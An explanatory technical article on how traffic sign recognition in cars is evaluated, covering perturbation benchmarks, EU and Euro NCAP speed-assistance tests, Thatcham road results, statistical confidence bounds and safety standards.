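Suppose a camera-only system finds 95 percent of signs, keeps track of 98 percent of those, reads 99 percent of the tracked signs correctly, and is right 97 percent of the time about whether a sign applies. It handles 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or 89.4 percent, of signs correctly. A classifier that read 99.9 percent correctly would make a tenth as many reading errors but raise the total only to 90.2 percent.

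*Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) counted a sign as correct only if the software detected and confirmed it before the car passed. By that measure, the system recognized about 90 percent of signs on American roads and 89 percent on French ones. Most of the French failures were missed signs, which a test on cropped signs can't measure. The software usually missed them because noise or an obstruction kept it from separating the digits.

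### Finding signs in degraded video

The 2017 Video and Image Processing Cup, a student competition, tested how well programs find and name signs in video with simulated weather and camera faults. Temel and AlRegib (2018) report in *Traffic Signs in the Wild* that teams developed their programs on 3,978 videos and the organisers tested them on another 1,755. The rules banned programs that used later frames to interpret earlier ones, which a program in a moving car could not do.

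The best entry had a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.55, where precision is the share of a program's reports that are correct. For every 100 signs, it found 32 and made about 26 false reports. The committee of CNNs that won the 2011 GTSRB competition labelled 99.46 percent of the cropped test images correctly.

Much of that gap comes from the test material. Temel and colleagues started with 98 unaltered videos and degraded them to make the other 5,635, some so severely that people could barely see the small signs. The dataset also counts a sign again in every frame where it appears, so its 1.7 million frames contain 2.2 million labelled signs. A car may need only a few good frames of each sign, so a program that finds a sign in a third of its frames could still be useful. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often production cars miss signs.

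The winning team, Neurons, used one network to identify the type of degradation, processed the video to reduce it, and then used separate networks to find and classify the signs. This resembles *DeepCert*'s proposal to switch networks as haze thickens, though Neurons changed the image processing instead of the classifier. The third-placed team, Markovians, also tracked signs between frames. For dirty lenses and shadow, it used a Kalman filter, which predicts a sign's next position from its earlier motion; for other conditions, it followed small patches of brightness. The teams' programs differed in so many ways that their ranking doesn't show how much tracking helped.

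### What repeated frames can correct

Suppose a network misreads each frame with a probability of 10 percent, and its errors in different frames are independent. The chance that it misreads at least three frames out of five is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

so a majority vote would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If the same 10 percent of signs fail in every frame, the vote is still wrong 10 percent of the time. Stickers and faded digits cause failures of this second kind, because they stay on the sign throughout the approach. So did the overexposed diamond-shaped sign that the 2011 committee repeatedly misread.

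Haze falls between these cases. The haze over a sign thins as the car approaches, and the sign gets larger in the image. A system that gives more weight to the last few frames could therefore read a sign correctly even if its classifier gets it wrong in most frames, while a system that fixes its answer early could keep a wrong one.

A haze test that scores every GTSRB image separately can't distinguish between these two designs. To compare them, a researcher would apply one fog density to all the frames of a car's approach to a sign, with less haze on the nearer frames, and score the final answer for each sign. The GTSRB test set is hard to use this way because its makers shuffled the frames, as Temel and colleagues note. The training set keeps them in order, so a researcher could hold back some of its signs for testing.

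### Relevance, maps and memory

A classifier can read a sign correctly and still mislead the driver. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) pictures speed-limit stickers on the back of a truck trailer. Such stickers usually give the truck's own limit, so a car behind it should ignore them. In the same paper's road tests, a BMW displayed 80 mph in a 30 mph urban area. It also failed to recognise a stop sign held by a school crossing guard, and in almost half of the encounters it mistook the guard for a small stationary vehicle.

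Sign designs also differ between countries. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained 108 networks on synthetic signs that were identical apart from the pictogram. The networks generalised poorly to designs absent from their training data, although a person who knows Austrian signs would recognise the German versions at once. The experiment used heavily degraded images and trained each network on one country's design. Manufacturers normally train on signs from many countries, so the effect in cars is probably smaller.

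When fog hides a speed-limit sign, a map can supply the limit, so a classifier's weakness in fog may never affect what the dashboard shows. At new roadworks the map is out of date and the car depends on its camera, so a system that gives the map too much weight could discard a correct reading. Maps can also contain recognition errors if their makers build them from camera readings. Zhao and colleagues turned recognised signs into map annotations in a road trial.

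Cars also retain a reading after the sign is out of view. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that three of four commercial models still retained a sign 60 seconds after a one-second view. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 800 m in that time. Retaining the reading lets the system work from a few clear frames, but it can also keep a wrong limit on display long after the frames that caused it. The cars showed speed limits only after passing the sign, so they could use the frames taken closest to it.

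### How the EU and Euro NCAP test speed assistance

The EU has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in all new cars since July 2024. ISA displays the speed limit and either warns drivers who exceed it or slows the car. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how an ISA system must perform before a car can go on sale.

In one test, the car passes at least three different speed-limit signs missing from its map and must display each limit within two seconds of passing the sign. This checks that the car can read temporary signs, but with only three signs, a system that misses a third of such signs would still pass about 30 percent of the time, since (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30. For all other signs showing a numerical limit, the manufacturer supplies documents instead.

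The second test is a drive on public roads. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, runs a longer drive under its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026):

| | EU approval | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 400 km, or just over 300 km if the score is stable | at least 2,000 km |
| Countries | no minimum | three to five |
| Driving in the dark | at least 15% | at least 10% |
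| Correct limit, by distance | at least 90% overall and 80% on each type of road | over 80% |
| Correct limit, by event | no requirement | "> 80 -10%" |
| Result of falling short | no approval | loss of up to 4 of 40 points |

The protocol doesn't explain the event threshold, which may mean 80 percent with a 10-point allowance. An event is a change in the legal limit, a change in the displayed limit, or a sign the car rightly ignores, such as a limit for trucks. The display must change no more than two seconds before or after the legal limit does. The distance score covers every kind of speed limit, while the event score covers only those the manufacturer says the system can handle.

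Until 2025 the Euro NCAP drive was 100 km long. According to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, the route is now longer and yields thousands of test points, and the test cars carry lidar, radar and cameras to establish the true speed limits.

The EU requirements don't apply in fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sun. They also don't cover signs that are faded, damaged, partly covered or visible to the camera for less than a second. These exclusions include many of the conditions that perturbation tests imitate, so a car can gain approval without recognising any signs in haze. The car must warn the driver if something blocks the camera, but not if the cause is temporary, such as glare.

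The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected to these exclusions in the draft rules. It warned that a required rate of 90 percent on good signs could mean a much lower rate on the signs drivers encounter. The draft quoted by ETSC required systems to handle 90 percent of sign-passing events correctly, whereas the final regulation measures its 90 percent by distance.

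Euro NCAP sets how much of the test driving is done by country, by road type and at night, but sets no share for weather, so fog affects the results only if the test drivers happen to encounter it. The protocol does cover wet roads, because some countries lower the speed limit on them. A car can earn 0.4 points for showing the correct wet-road limit, which requires it to detect that the road is wet as well as read the sign.

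In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published a draft rating test for intelligent speed assistance in June 2026. IIHS runs the test on a closed track. Its *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026) bases the requirements on when the system is on, what it displays and when it warns the driver.

### Three production cars on British roads

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles to compare distance scores with event scores. These are the results, from Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*:

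| Car | Correct by distance (%) | Correct by event (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4 | 90.3 |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98 | 82.6 |
| MG ZS | 91.3 | 74.3 |

Measured by distance, all three cars are above the EU's 90 percent. Their event scores are lower because many errors are short. On a hypothetical 100 km route with 50 speed-limit changes, a car might show the wrong limit after ten changes, for 500 m each time. It would be right for 95 percent of the distance but only 80 percent of the events. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, so legally permitted delays in updating don't explain the gap.

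The published causes have little to do with weather. The Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map was weaker, and with LED signs. The MG did worst. According to Euro NCAP, the hybrid ZS combines map data with live camera images, so using both sources evidently doesn't guarantee a reliable result.

All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out impossible values (quoted in Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). This would remove some errors without changing the classifier.

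Thatcham's results give a better idea of what drivers experience than any GTSRB score, but they cover only three cars in one country. They also don't separate fog or rain from clear weather, so they can't show whether performance on simulated haze predicts performance on the road.

### From error rates to risk

To estimate how often a system will be wrong in use, an engineer can multiply its error rate e(c) in each condition c by the share of signs P(c) that it meets in that condition, and add up the results:

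overall error = Σ P(c) · e(c).

Here are two invented networks on two invented routes, with all figures in percent:

| Network | Error in clear air | Error in dense haze | Overall, with 2% of signs in haze | Overall, with 10% of signs in haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 1.58 | 3.9 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 2.16 | 2.8 |

Network A is better on the first route and network B on the second. The ranking changes when haze affects one sign in 21, or about 4.8 percent. An engineer who doesn't know whether the share is 2 or 10 percent can't choose between the networks, even if they know the error rates precisely.

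The shares should be percentages of signs rather than of distance driven, since a motorway has far fewer speed-limit signs per kilometre than a town. They should also refer to conditions as severe as those in the test. A weather station might record fog on 5 percent of mornings, but a sign 10 m away in light fog has a haze level of only about 0.03.

Risk also depends on what each error leads to, but an event score counts all errors equally. Suppose that 40 percent of A's errors, but only 10 percent of B's, show a limit that is dangerously high. On the first route, A then makes a dangerous error on 0.63 percent of signs and B on 0.22 percent, although A makes fewer errors in total. Thatcham's cars also differed in the size of their errors. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually 10 mph out when it was wrong, while the BMW was much further out.

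A misread speed limit is more serious in some cars than in others. If the car only displays the limit, an attentive driver can ignore the error. If the limit also sets the cruise control, the error can make the car brake or accelerate sharply. Thatcham argues that frequent errors also annoy drivers, who then switch the system off and lose its benefit.

### How many signs a test contains

The GTSRB test set has 12,630 images, but at 30 frames per sign they show only about 421 physical signs. This small number of signs limits the conclusions that can be drawn about rare errors.

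Suppose a network makes no errors in n independent trials. The 95 percent upper bound on its true error rate p is the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/n. With 12,630 independent images, the bound would be 0.024 percent. With 421 independent signs, it is 0.71 percent, about 30 times higher.

The correct bound lies between these figures, because frames of one sign are similar but not identical. To adjust for such clusters, survey statisticians divide the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per cluster and ρ measures how strongly errors within a cluster are correlated. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 12,630 images are equivalent to about 815 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.37 percent. Engineers cannot estimate ρ from a test with no errors, so a cautious engineer would count signs instead of images.

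*DeepCert*'s speed-limit test set contains images of only 137 signs. Even if a classifier made no errors on them, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its error rate would be 2.2 percent. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 percent, a team would need to test about 3,000 signs without an error, or roughly 90,000 images at 30 frames per sign.

Simulated conditions don't increase the number of signs. Applying five haze levels to the GTSRB test set produces 63,150 images of the same 421 signs. Maletzky and colleagues made 84,000 images for each pictogram design from 14 photographs, and set aside two of the photographs for testing. Their comparison of designs is fair because every design appears on the same backgrounds, but two photographs can't represent the range of signs on a road.

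The bound also holds only if the test signs are a random sample of those the car will meet. GTSRB's signs come from German roads in daytime in 2010, so even the 0.71 percent bound doesn't apply to driving in Poland, at night or with a different camera.

Road tests have similar limits. Euro NCAP states in its protocol for trucks that the test is not meant to provide statistically significant evidence. A long drive passes many signs, but it records them all from one car, with one camera, during a few weeks of weather.

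### What a safety argument can use

A safety argument explains why a system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain and links each claim to evidence. Standards and laws describe what such an argument should contain, but none of those discussed here requires a particular score on GTSRB, CIFAR-10 or any other public dataset. The vehicle rules and Euro NCAP's protocol do set numerical pass marks for speed assistance, but these apply to the whole system.

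AMLAS, voluntary guidance that the University of York published in 2021 and Paterson helped write, starts with what the vehicle must do safely and derives requirements for the machine-learning component from that. It then covers data, training, verification and deployment. A perturbation test, such as one for haze, is part of verification. The range of haze to test has to come from the earlier requirements, so a team can't adopt 0 to 0.5 just because a published paper used it. The developer also has to decide what accuracy is required, because AMLAS doesn't specify it.

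Failures in simulation are especially useful under ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera and software misread a sign in low sun. Circumstances like low sun are called triggering conditions, and developers are expected to search for ones they don't yet know about. If a network confuses 30 with 80 at a certain level of simulated haze, that level is a candidate, and engineers can then look for it on the road. The developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them.

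ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI in road vehicles, including the choice of data and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

The closest guidance for formal proofs is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a 2021 technical report that surveys methods, and Part 2 is a 2023 standard on formal methods. A third part, on statistical methods, was still in draft in 2025. Under this guidance, a proof must define the inputs it covers. For a Marabou query, that means specifying the photograph, the haze formula and the range of ε.

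Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but doesn't give a number. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The article doesn't apply directly to sign recognition in cars, because the Act largely exempts products covered by EU vehicle-approval law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules.

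A team could use perturbation results to support a narrow claim, such as that a network correctly read a stated share of 421 signs at every tested haze level up to 0.5. It could also use the failures to justify a design decision, such as relying on the map or displaying no limit when visibility drops below 100 m. To claim that drivers will see the right limit in fog, the team would need to test the complete system in real fog, on enough different signs to support its stated error rate.
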